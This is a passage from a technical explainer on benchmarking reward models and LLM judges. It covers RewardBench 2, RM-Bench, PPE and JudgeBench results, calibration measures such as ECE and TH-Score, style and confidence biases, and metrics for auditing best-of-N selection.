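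The third is PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which Frick, Li and colleagues describe in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. It has two parts. One has 16,038 pairs of answers with preferences from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, and every answer has a verifiable correctness label. With 32 labelled answers to a prompt, a tester can work out what best-of-N would return at any N up to 32 and compare that with a random choice and with the best answer available. The drawback, as Malik and colleagues point out, is that these prompts come from public tests such as MATH and MMLU. Developers use the same tests to measure their policies, so the questions may have been in a reward model's training data.

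RewardBench 2 tries to avoid contamination. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Contamination had damaged the first RewardBench. Its Hugging Face leaderboard is now frozen and carries a warning that many top models had trained on contaminated data.

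| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors, often subtle ones deep in the text |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Reach incorrect results |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | Comply with it |
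| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally right answers | Anything else |

The answers come from 20 language models, except for a few written by people. Some wrong answers are natural mistakes, and others come from models told to insert an error. Some labels are more reliable than others. A program checks the constraints in the instruction-following domain, and the team verified every math item by hand. In the factuality domain, an answer gets its label when two language models agree on it, and people only spot-checked the results. An LLM judge that misses the same errors as those two models could score slightly higher there than it should.

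In every domain except Ties, the score is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first among four candidates. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 instruction-following prompts together count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

### How LLM judges take the test

Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting an LLM judge. With the listwise prompt, the judge sees all four answers and picks the best. With the pointwise prompt, it rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the highest rating wins. The right answer often tied with wrong ones for the top rating. The judge then got half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie, which is what random tie-breaking would earn on average.

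The published score for each judge is the better of its results in the two settings. Taking the higher of two noisy results slightly favours LLM judges, for the same reason that best-of-N inflates the winning score. Users also need the better setting to get the same performance. Picking one of four answers in a single prompt doesn't carry over directly to sixteen candidates. The benchmark has the same difficulty with Ties, where one prompt can have more than 20 answers. Its instructions require separate ratings for Ties, according to the copy on Ecosyste.ms.

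Here are four of the leading results in the paper.

| Scorer | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (LLM judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
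| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The general-purpose models in this table date from 2025, so the table is a poor guide to which scorer is best now. It does show that an average can obscure large differences between categories. The Skywork model has the highest average with only 8 billion parameters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher on math and 18 points lower on Focus. For reranking solutions to equations, the math score is more useful than the average.

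Small differences in the average mean little. With these numbers of prompts, sampling error alone is about 2 points either way on the top model's overall score and about 7 points on its instruction-following score, so its 2-point lead over the second model could be luck.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign of harder data, but part of the drop comes from the change from two candidates to four. One of the reward models they trained scored 78.8% on the old benchmark. The simple model with normal errors predicts that this would fall to 59% with four candidates, and the reward model scored 60.0% on RewardBench 2. Another scored 88.9% on the old benchmark and 72.6% on the new one, where the predicted score was 76%. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so the close match in the first case is partly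 luck. Still, a score of 60% on the new benchmark is not evidence of a much worse result than 79% on the old one.

### The Ties score

The Ties domain, which includes the earlier question about the colours of the rainbow, tests both the order of the scores and the size of the gaps between them. Its score depends on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Malik and colleagues describe the combination in words, as a weighted score, but don't state the weights.

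With right answers $R$ and wrong answers $W$ to one prompt, the natural way to write the two checks is

$$\min_{R} r > \max_{W} r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{R} r - \max_{W} r \;>\; \max_{R} r - \min_{R} r$$

The gap on the left side of the second check has to start from the lowest-scoring right answer. Starting from the highest-scoring one would make the second check redundant, because it would hold whenever the first did.

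Suppose a reward model scores three right answers to a prompt 5.0, 4.6 and 4.5, and a wrong one 3.0. It passes both checks, because the order is correct and the gap between right and wrong (4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5) is larger than the spread among the right answers (5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5). If the first right answer scored 9.0 instead, the order and the gap would not change, but the right answers would span 4.5, so the model would fail the second check. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these new scores imply that 99% of people would prefer the first right answer to the second, and that only 82% would prefer the lowest right answer to the wrong one.

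Best-of-N would return a correct answer in both cases, so a user who only wants to rerank answers can give the second check little weight.

If an LLM judge rates answers in whole numbers, a one-point change in one rating can make it fail the second check. A judge that gives the right answers 9, 9 and 9 and the wrong one 8 passes, because the gap is 1 and the right answers' ratings span 0. If it gives one of the right answers a 10 instead, the gap and the span are both 1, and it fails.

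Ordinary top-1 accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. An item fails whether a wrong answer wins by 0.01 or by 5, although a gap of 0.01 implies almost even odds that either answer is better. A right answer that wins by 0.01 passes. Top-1 accuracy therefore penalizes a wrong order regardless of the reward model's confidence, and it can't show when a model is far too confident. In RewardBench 2, only the margin check in Ties takes confidence into account.

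Even that check measures only relative confidence. Multiplying the passing scores by ten gives 50, 46, 45 and 30, which also pass because both gaps grow by the same factor. But the model now predicts a 99% preference for one right answer over another that is just as good, and only a calibration test would catch that kind of over-confidence.

### Rewordings and style

A reward model can do well on fixed items and still be brittle, because each item tests it on only one wording. To test for this, Wu and colleagues built reWordBench in 2025 by making surface changes, such as typos and paraphrases, to items from the first RewardBench. The benchmark measures whether reward models stay correct after these changes. Malik and colleagues cite this work as evidence of "surprising brittleness" in reward models.

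The drop in accuracy on such a test understates the harm in best-of-N selection. Suppose a judge scores a right solution 1 point above a wrong one on average, and rewording either solution shifts its score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The right solution will score higher than a single wrong one 92% of the time, but higher than all of fifteen phrasings of the same wrong solution only about 60% of the time.

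Style causes a more predictable kind of error, and the first RewardBench made it hard to see. In its easiest chat subset, the chosen answers average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646, according to the statistics on Hugging Face. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would do very well there. In another subset the rejected answers are longer, so the same bias would hurt the judge's score, but the overall score mixes the two effects.

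*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from substance. For most items, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so neither answer has the style of a stronger model. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers to dangerous requests. The team deliberately put an error in each wrong chat answer, and people checked both versions. Each answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

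The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts in chat, safety, math and code. Each prompt has a right answer in three styles and a wrong answer in three styles, which makes nine right-wrong comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues sort these comparisons into three groups.

- Easy comparisons give the right answer the more elaborate style.
- Normal comparisons give both answers the same style.
- Hard comparisons give the wrong answer the more elaborate style. In chat, a hard comparison can set a right answer of 40 tokens against a wrong one of almost 490.

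One of their examples has three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and a copy with one wrong word, "entanglement" instead of "superposition", 4.47. A longer version of the wrong copy scored 4.66, so best-of-N would pick it from these three candidates. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the few extra words raised it by 0.19. The reward model wasn't over-confident about the longer answer, since its lead of 0.18 over the right one corresponds to a predicted preference of only 54%.

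Among nearly 40 reward models, the best averaged about 70% over the nine comparisons, where chance is 50%. On the hard comparisons, even leading models such as Skywork-Reward scored only 46.6%. These results are from 2024, and style may affect newer reward models less.

Hard accuracy probably overstates the damage in best-of-N, though. A judge that adds 1 point for a right answer and 1.5 points for Markdown would get every normal comparison right, but it would prefer a wrong answer with Markdown (1.5) to a right one without it (1.0). If some right candidate also has Markdown, it scores 2.5 and wins. The bias therefore lowers accuracy only when a wrong candidate has Markdown and no right one does. One policy's answers to one prompt often share a format, which would limit the damage. But their lengths can still differ a lot, and the longest of the sixteen may well be wrong.

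### Does the benchmark score predict best-of-N results?

Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets in mathematics, code, facts, reasoning and instruction following, then had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the answers it selected was 0.87, so the benchmark score accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in best-of-16 results.

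The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model that the team deliberately picked. With stronger policies, most of the 16 answers were right, so all reward models looked similar and results on the different test sets no longer agreed. A benchmark score is therefore a weaker guide to best-of-N performance when the policy rarely fails on the prompts in question.

The wide range of reward models in the study also raises the correlation. The paper lists full results for 17 of them, including three low-scoring models that Malik and colleagues describe as deliberately trained on flipped preferences. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.92 across all 17 models, but 0.66 without those three. Nine of the remaining 14 have benchmark scores between 59 and 69, and among them the correlation is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero for so few models. RewardBench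 2 easily separates good reward models from broken ones, but it didn't help in choosing between the decent models in this group.

(The preference pairs in PPE did much better on the same nine models, with a correlation of 0.85. That comes from a small group of related models singled out after the fact, so it is no reason to prefer pairs in general.)

| Base model and preference data of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO training |
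|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork and Tulu data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

(The last two columns average over different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

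In the third and fourth rows, the reward model trained on Skywork data leads the other by 6.7 points on the benchmark but trails it by 3.6 points in best-of-16. Most of its lead comes from the Focus domain, where it scores 93.7 against 59.8, which adds 5.7 points to its average. On Factuality it is behind, 62.9 to 70.3. Across the 113 reward models, Factuality was the domain that best predicted best-of-16 results, and Focus was among the weaker predictors. This model's plain average was much higher because of a skill that the seven test sets hardly used.

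Matching a test's content to the task may therefore matter as much as the number of candidates. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used only pairs of answers in *Personalized RewardBench*, but claim that it predicts best-of-N results better than earlier tests of personalisation. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that meets a particular user's wishes and one that ignores them but is otherwise sound. The best scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on at most 75.9% of pairs in any of the three subject areas.

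Two details weaken the result. First, the scorers normally didn't see the user's history, so they couldn't directly know what that user wanted. Ma and colleagues think the scorers beat chance because personal wishes overlap with general ones. Another possible reason is that human raters also gave the rejected answers lower marks for general quality, by 0.3 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale, which a judge could have detected. Second, the best-of-N results used the same personal criteria as the benchmark, so good agreement between the two is expected. That agreement supports testing a judge on prompts and criteria close to one's own more than it supports this benchmark in particular.

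The benchmark is a much weaker guide when the reward model's score is used as a training reward. Malik and colleagues used the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model towards answers with higher scores. Before training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on their tasks. Nine reward models built from Tulu models and trained on data that included the Tulu preferences all raised this average to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, which also did best in best-of-16 selection, raised the average only to 54.5.

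That reward model was built on Llama 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. The three reward models with this mismatch had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 but, excluding the deliberately bad models, gave the smallest gains in PPO. Reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs, gave intermediate gains. For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues consider it reasonable to download a high-scoring reward model and use it as it is. For PPO, they recommend applying a high-scoring model's training recipe to a base model from the policy's family.

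## Checking how sure an LLM judge is against how often it is right

Even the judge with the best benchmark score makes mistakes, and its confidence is useful if it helps a user find them. A calibration test checks this by comparing the judge's confidence in its verdicts with how often they are right.

### Running the test

1. Collect pairs with one right and one wrong answer, preferably written by the policy that the judge will select from. A strong model's answer set against a weak model's makes an easier pair than two answers from one policy.
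2. Choose a readout (the written percentage, the probability of the verdict token or the share of repeated runs) and use the same one throughout. A linear probe, which is a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations, is another option.
3. Run every pair in both orders.
4. Bin the verdicts by confidence and plot a reliability diagram.
5. Repeat the plot for easy and hard prompts, for each domain and for each source of answers.

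The number of verdicts in each bin limits how precisely the plot can show the judge's accuracy. In a bin where the judge is right 80% of the time, 100 verdicts give a standard error of 4 percentage points, and 400 give 2.

Measuring calibration separately on easy and hard prompts matters because a judge can be well calibrated on average but over-confident on the hard ones. Suppose a judge states 80% confidence in every verdict, and is right 95% of the time on easy prompts and 65% of the time on hard ones. If half the prompts are hard, it is right 80% of the time overall and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it is over-confident by 15 points on hard prompts. Best-of-N depends most on the judge for these prompts, since nearly any candidate is good enough on easy ones.

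Prompt difficulty needs a measure that doesn't involve the judge, such as the share of the policy's answers that are right. If a tester instead calls a prompt hard because the judge got it wrong, every judge will look over-confident on hard prompts, even a perfectly calibrated one.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian and colleagues ran their 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. The results for five of the judges are below, with accuracy first and ECE second, both in per cent.

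| Judge | Stated percentage | Share of ten runs | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 / 12.1 | 85.4 / 7.2 | 78.3 / 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 / 18.0 | 64.3 / 34.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 / 26.4 | 63.1 / 34.9 | 63.4 / 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 / 39.3 | 49.7 / 47.1 | 50.9 / 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 / 47.4 | 42.9 / 54.3 | 43.4 / 53.5 |

When a judge is over-confident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy and ECE in a cell gives the average confidence. For GPT-4.1, that is about 90% when it writes a percentage and about 98% with either of the other readouts, while its accuracy stays at 63%. When token probabilities crowd near 0 and 1 like this, almost all the verdicts fall in the last bin of a reliability diagram, far below the diagonal.

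Repeated sampling didn't help most of these judges. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence over ten runs works out to nearly 99%, so it almost always gave the same verdict all ten times, whether or not the verdict was right. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, whose majority verdict was right 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a single verdict. Its runs disagreed often enough for a vote to correct some mistakes.

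The figures for the weakest judges are hard to interpret. Random guessing would be right on half the pairs, but with stated confidence GPT-4.1-nano was right on 27% and Mistral-Nemo on 20%. Reversing all of Mistral-Nemo's verdicts would make it the most accurate of the 14 judges. Results this far below chance suggest an effect of the set-up, such as a strong preference for one position when the right answer is usually in the other, or a rule that counts unreadable replies as wrong. The paper doesn't explain them. Mistral-Nemo's ECE of 74 points may therefore be a poor measure of its calibration, and the results for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence of over-confidence. All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and a more accurate judge with the same confidence would have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy.

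### Stated confidence that hardly varies

Assuming GPT-4.1 never states less than 15% confidence in an answer it has just picked, it put 38% of its verdicts in the top ten points of the confidence scale and another 36% in the five points below that. Although most of the confidence figures are close together, Tian and colleagues' breakdown by interval is enough to recover the number of right verdicts at each level.

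| GPT-4.1's stated confidence | Verdicts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten points of the scale | 133 | 83% |
| Next five points | 127 | 54% |
| Anything lower | 90 | 46% |

GPT-4.1's confidence is badly calibrated but moderately informative. A difference of a few points in the confidence it states separates fairly good verdicts from ones that are right about half the time. If we draw one right and one wrong verdict at random, the right one is in the higher-confidence group 68% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure is called the AUC, and 50% would mean that confidence carries no information about whether a verdict is right.

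One likely cause of the crowding is the training that turns a language model into an assistant, which most LLM judges have had. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested two models before and after training on human preferences. They asked the models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before the training, but most were near the top afterwards.

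### What TH-Score measures

Tian and colleagues argue that ECE ignores the confidence levels at which people act, because a pipeline typically accepts verdicts above one threshold and discards those below another. Their TH-Score looks only at verdicts within $\epsilon$ of either end of the scale, with $\epsilon$ set to 10 points in the main experiments:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,a-0.5}-1\right)\times p$$

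Here $a$ is the accuracy of those verdicts and $p$ is their percentage of all verdicts. A judge that is right half the time at the extremes scores zero, and one that is right less often scores below zero.

TH-Score is better read as a measure of how many verdicts a judge gives with very high or very low confidence, and how accurate those verdicts are. It doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because its formula never compares accuracy with confidence. A judge that gives 30% of its verdicts an average confidence of 95%, and is right on 95% of them, scores 17.0. A second judge that gives 80% of its verdicts the same confidence, but is right on only 75% of them, is over-confident by 20 points. It still scores 22.7, because more of its verdicts count. TH-Score also lowers a judge's score for a wrong verdict given with 5% confidence, although a calibrated judge should usually be wrong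 at that level.

(The published scores are also about half what the printed formula gives. For example, DeepSeek-R1 gets 12.1 where the formula gives 24.3. Two of the paper's tables swap the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so a ranking by TH-Score is not safe.)

The same paper proposes a remedy called LLM-as-a-Fuser, in which one language model reads the verdicts and written reasons of several judges and then decides. A majority vote of the judges was right on 80.0% of the pairs, with an ECE of 10.8. With Qwen3 as the fuser, accuracy rose to 86.3% and ECE fell to 6.4. Qwen3 overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of those cases. With GPT-4o as the fuser, accuracy was 49.7%, and it overruled a correct majority 112 times.

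Fusing changes verdicts as well as confidence, so it could change which candidate wins in best-of-N. But DeepSeek-R1 alone, voting over ten runs, reached 85.4% accuracy and an ECE of 7.2. The best of twelve fusers, picked by its score on the same 350 pairs, got three more right.

### Verdicts that flip with the order of the answers

Showing the judge each pair in both orders can reveal over-confidence without any labels. If the judge's preferred answer flips when the order is swapped, exactly one of its two verdicts is right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50% whatever its confidence. A judge that flips on a share $f$ of pairs can be right on at most $1-f/2$ of its verdicts. If it flips on 20% of pairs and its average confidence is 97%, its accuracy is 90% at best, so it is over-confident by at least 7 points.

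The same test shows which verdicts to distrust. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and a 10% chance when A comes second. The average is 52.5%, so the judge has almost no preference between the answers, though its verdict in either order alone would have looked confident. Tian and colleagues don't report how often their judges change their verdicts when the order is swapped, and some of the over-confidence they measured could come from this order effect.

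### Higher scores for answers that sound certain

The confidence an answer expresses can also affect its score. Leng and colleagues tested this on the pairs in the first RewardBench by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers, using a random whole number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. They scored the pairs with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and with Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy that was trained directly on preferences and whose probabilities can serve as scores.

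| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair: prefers the chosen answer | 92% | 75% |
| Chosen answer with low confidence, rejected answer with high: prefers the chosen answer | 41% | 64% |
| Two copies of the chosen answer: prefers the one with high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Two copies of the rejected answer: prefers the one with high confidence | 87% | 59% |

In the second row, adding one line made ArmoRM prefer the worse answer in most pairs. In the last two rows, both models favored high confidence almost as much in rejected answers as in chosen ones. A rejected answer may be worse than the chosen one without being wrong, so some of that preference could be harmless. The bias is much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO.

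Later work found a similar bias against ordinary hedges like "I think", which matter more in practice because few real candidates end with a confidence line. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), a capable reward model should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All the reward models it tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. The paper's debiasing method reduced the problem in every model but evidently has to be applied to each one.

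Sounding more certain doesn't always raise a response's score. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes earlier experiments in which plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones such as "I am certain that", and hedged statements got negative scores. (In a Bradley–Terry model, a negative score means nothing by itself.) The bias is therefore mostly against hedging.

Best-of-N makes such a bias more visible to users. Suppose the policy is unsure about a fact and hedges in three answers out of four. If the judge always scores unhedged answers higher, best-of-16 will select one 99% of the time, because 16 samples almost always include at least one. This can raise accuracy if the policy hedges more when it is wrong, but the user no longer sees that the policy was unsure.

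Leng and colleagues propose two training corrections. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On GSM8K, a Llama policy trained with PPO-M had an ECE 6.4 points lower than one trained with ordinary PPO and was 2.7 points more accurate. The fine-tuned reward model could also be used in best-of-N, where it would mainly affect the scores of candidates that state a confidence.

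The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward. Let $\hat r$ be the score without the confidence line, $\Delta$ a running average of past scores and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With the settings in the paper, the adjusted reward $r$ simplifies to

$$r - \Delta = 2s\,(\hat r - \Delta)$$

Stated confidence scales the gap between the answer's score and the average. The gap doubles at $s=1$ and vanishes at $s=0$. Both methods reduced calibration error in the experiments, but this formula doesn't reward honest probabilities. It is linear in $s$, so a policy whose expected score is above average maximizes its reward by stating full confidence, even if it is only slightly more likely than not to be right.

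### Confidence in one winner out of four

Pairs test whether a judge knows which of two answers is better, while best-of-N needs to know how likely the top candidate is to be the right one. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, call the second property top-1 calibration. They measured it for reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out Ties, by turning the four scores for each prompt into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers:

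$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r_j}}$$

(The formula printed in the paper's appendix divides raw scores by their sum, which fails when scores are negative. A footnote elsewhere suggests that the team exponentiated them first.)

Thies and colleagues prove that calibration on pairs and top-1 calibration don't imply each other. For example, suppose half of all people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. People split evenly on every pair, so a reward model that gives all three answers the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But it predicts that a third of people will rank B first, when nobody does.

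On RewardBench 2, better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest in the Focus and Safety domains and weakest in Math and instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in Focus and Safety, so confidence can track it, whereas one small mistake makes a mathematical answer wrong. Domain size may also matter. Focus and Safety supply 54% of the test prompts, and Math and instruction following only 19%, so the calibration error depends more on Focus and Safety.

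Some of the link between calibration and accuracy is automatic. When several judges are over-confident and have similar average confidence, the more accurate one has a smaller gap between its confidence and its accuracy. A high overall benchmark score is weak evidence that a judge's winning probability can be trusted when selecting answers to mathematical problems.

Thies and colleagues also pool the predictions for all four candidates when they compute ECE, which understates the gap for the winner. Suppose a reward model always gives its top candidate 97% and the others 1% each, but the top candidate is right only 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The winner's probability is 27 points too high, yet the pooled ECE is 0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 9 = 13.5 points. With sixteen candidates and the same 27-point error for the winner, it would be 3.4 points. A test for best-of-N should therefore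 also report the gap for winners alone.

### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also learn a probability for each possible rating. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to assign a probability to each digit from 1 to 9. The training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. A second version adds labels of good, normal or bad, which steer the probability towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. For selection, each answer's score is its average rating, weighted by probability.

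| 32-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, without this training | 69.6% | 26.7 |
| Trained on preferences | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| Trained on preferences and quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2 |

These results measure whether the model puts an answer in the right one of the three quality groups, which the last version was trained to do. They don't measure whether its preferences between answers are well calibrated. If all three models were over-confident in every bin, their average confidence was 96%, 92% and 96%. The last model would then be as confident on average as the untrained one, and its ECE would be lower because it was right more often.

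The quality labels also had mixed effects on ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the first RewardBench fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, while accuracy on PPE's correctness tasks rose from 66.1% to 67.3%. A lower ECE here is therefore poor evidence that the model picks better answers in best-of-N.

To turn two rating distributions into a preference probability, a user has to split the ties. Suppose the model puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 for both answers. Each answer then has a 24% chance of getting the higher rating. The other 52% is the chance of a tie, which the training formula doesn't assign to either answer. Splitting it evenly gives a preference probability of 50%.

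### What a low ECE can hide

A model that always states the base rate as its confidence has an ECE of zero, as in the earlier example with 60% confidence in every verdict. If one in four candidates is right, a reward model that gives every candidate 25% is perfectly calibrated, but best-of-N with its scores picks at random. Reporting AUC or accuracy alongside ECE reveals this problem, because neither would be better than chance.

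The ECE also depends on how the verdicts are binned. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 82% confidence and is right on 92 of them, and another 100 at 88% and is right on 78. In one bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 85% gives an ECE of 10 points. A common check is to repeat the calculation with bins that each hold the same number of verdicts. This made little difference for the stated confidences that Tian and colleagues collected, changing no judge's ECE by more than 1.3 points.

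Small samples inflate ECE because it counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, in either direction, as errors. A perfectly calibrated judge that gave 350 verdicts, spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100% confidence, would still have an average ECE of about 5 points. If all its verdicts were at 95% confidence, the average would be about 1 point. The best ECE on JudgeBench, 6 or 7, could therefore be close to what a perfectly calibrated judge would get, but GPT-4.1's 26 to 35 is too high to explain this way.

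Tian and colleagues also report the largest gap in any single bin, which is even more sensitive to chance. With ten runs, DeepSeek-R1 has an ECE of 7 but a largest gap of exactly 70 points. A bin containing only one verdict would have this gap if seven of the ten runs favoured that verdict and it was wrong.

ECE also tends towards zero when there are many possible outcomes. Thies and colleagues point out that a model ranking many items has to give each possible order a tiny probability, so even a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten produces a tiny absolute gap. They suggest measuring ECE on pairs first. If it is above 10 points, the model's probabilities for longer rankings can't be calibrated either.

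### Confident errors and labels that people dispute

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. That is nearly true of JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong, but labels in preference data often record one person's opinion. When a judge is 95% sure of A and the label is B, the judge may be wrong, the labeller may have made a mistake, or people may disagree about which answer is better.

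Before calling a judge miscalibrated, a tester has to decide whether its confidence should predict the choice of one random person or the majority choice of a large panel. If 70% of people prefer A, a judge predicting one person's choice is calibrated if it gives A 70%, while a judge predicting the panel's majority may be calibrated at 99%. Tested against labels from single people, the judge that gives 99% will look over-confident by 29 points.

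Slips can be corrected for if the tester knows how common they are. Let $a$ be the judge's true accuracy and $e$ the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose the two kinds of error are independent. The judge then agrees with the labels at the rate

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time will agree with only 86% of the labels. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the gap in the earlier example of over-confidence, where the judge's stated confidence is 95% but it agrees with 75% of the labels. At that error rate, the judge's true accuracy would be 81%, and it would be over-confident by 14 points instead of 20. To explain the whole gap, 22% of the labels would have to be wrong.

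To estimate $e$, a tester can ask several new people to label a sample of the pairs without seeing the judge's verdict or the old label. If nearly all of them disagree with the judge, the judge was wrong. The old label was probably a mistake if nearly all of them agree with the judge. If they split evenly, the pair has no single right answer, and high confidence in either answer is wrong if the score is meant to predict what people prefer.

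The sample has to include verdicts that agreed with the old labels, because relabelling only the apparent errors can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it. In the example, 400 verdicts would include 100 apparent errors, about a third of them caused by wrong labels. But in 7 or 8 of the 300 apparently correct cases, the verdict and the label would both be wrong.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* claims that a distribution of ratings can represent disagreement directly, with one peak for each group of annotators. A judge that puts half its probability on a 2 and half on an 8 may be describing two such groups, but it would produce the same distribution if all the annotators agreed and the judge was uncertain whether the answer was right. Distinguishing these cases requires several labels per answer too.

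## Auditing the choice among answers to the same prompt

Calibration tests check a judge's confidence, but best-of-N uses only the judge's choice among several answers to the same prompt. A team can test that choice directly if it has several answers to each prompt and a trusted quality label for every answer.

### Five numbers to compute

Suppose four candidates have qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect judge gets 0.90. Recovery is the share of that difference that the judge achieves, with each term averaged over all prompts:

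$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

A judge that always picks the second-best candidate gets 0.70, which is below the random average, so its recovery is about −27%. A judge that picks the best candidate 40% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other three averages 0.774, for a recovery of 20%. If a judge gives all four the same score, the pick is random and recovery is zero.

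Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best candidate. It counts all misses equally, while recovery depends on how much quality is lost in each miss. With candidate qualities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.40 and 0.30, a judge that always picks the second-best has a top-1 accuracy of zero and a recovery of 96%.

The tie rate is the share of pairs of candidate answers to the same prompt that the judge scores equally. A tie is false if the two answers differ in quality.

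Global correlation compares scores with quality labels over all answers to all prompts. Within-prompt correlation makes the same comparison after subtracting each prompt's average score from its scores and its average quality from its labels. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have qualities 0.9 and 0.8 and get scores of 80 and 90, while two answers to a hard prompt have qualities 0.3 and 0.2 and get 20 and 30. The global correlation is 0.95 and the within-prompt correlation is −1. The judge's scores separate the easy prompt from the hard one, but the judge picks the worse answer to each.

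### A judge with a respectable correlation

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured all five on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate answers: two from Llama-3.3-70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. According to the paper, GPT-5 scored each answer on its own from 0 to 100.

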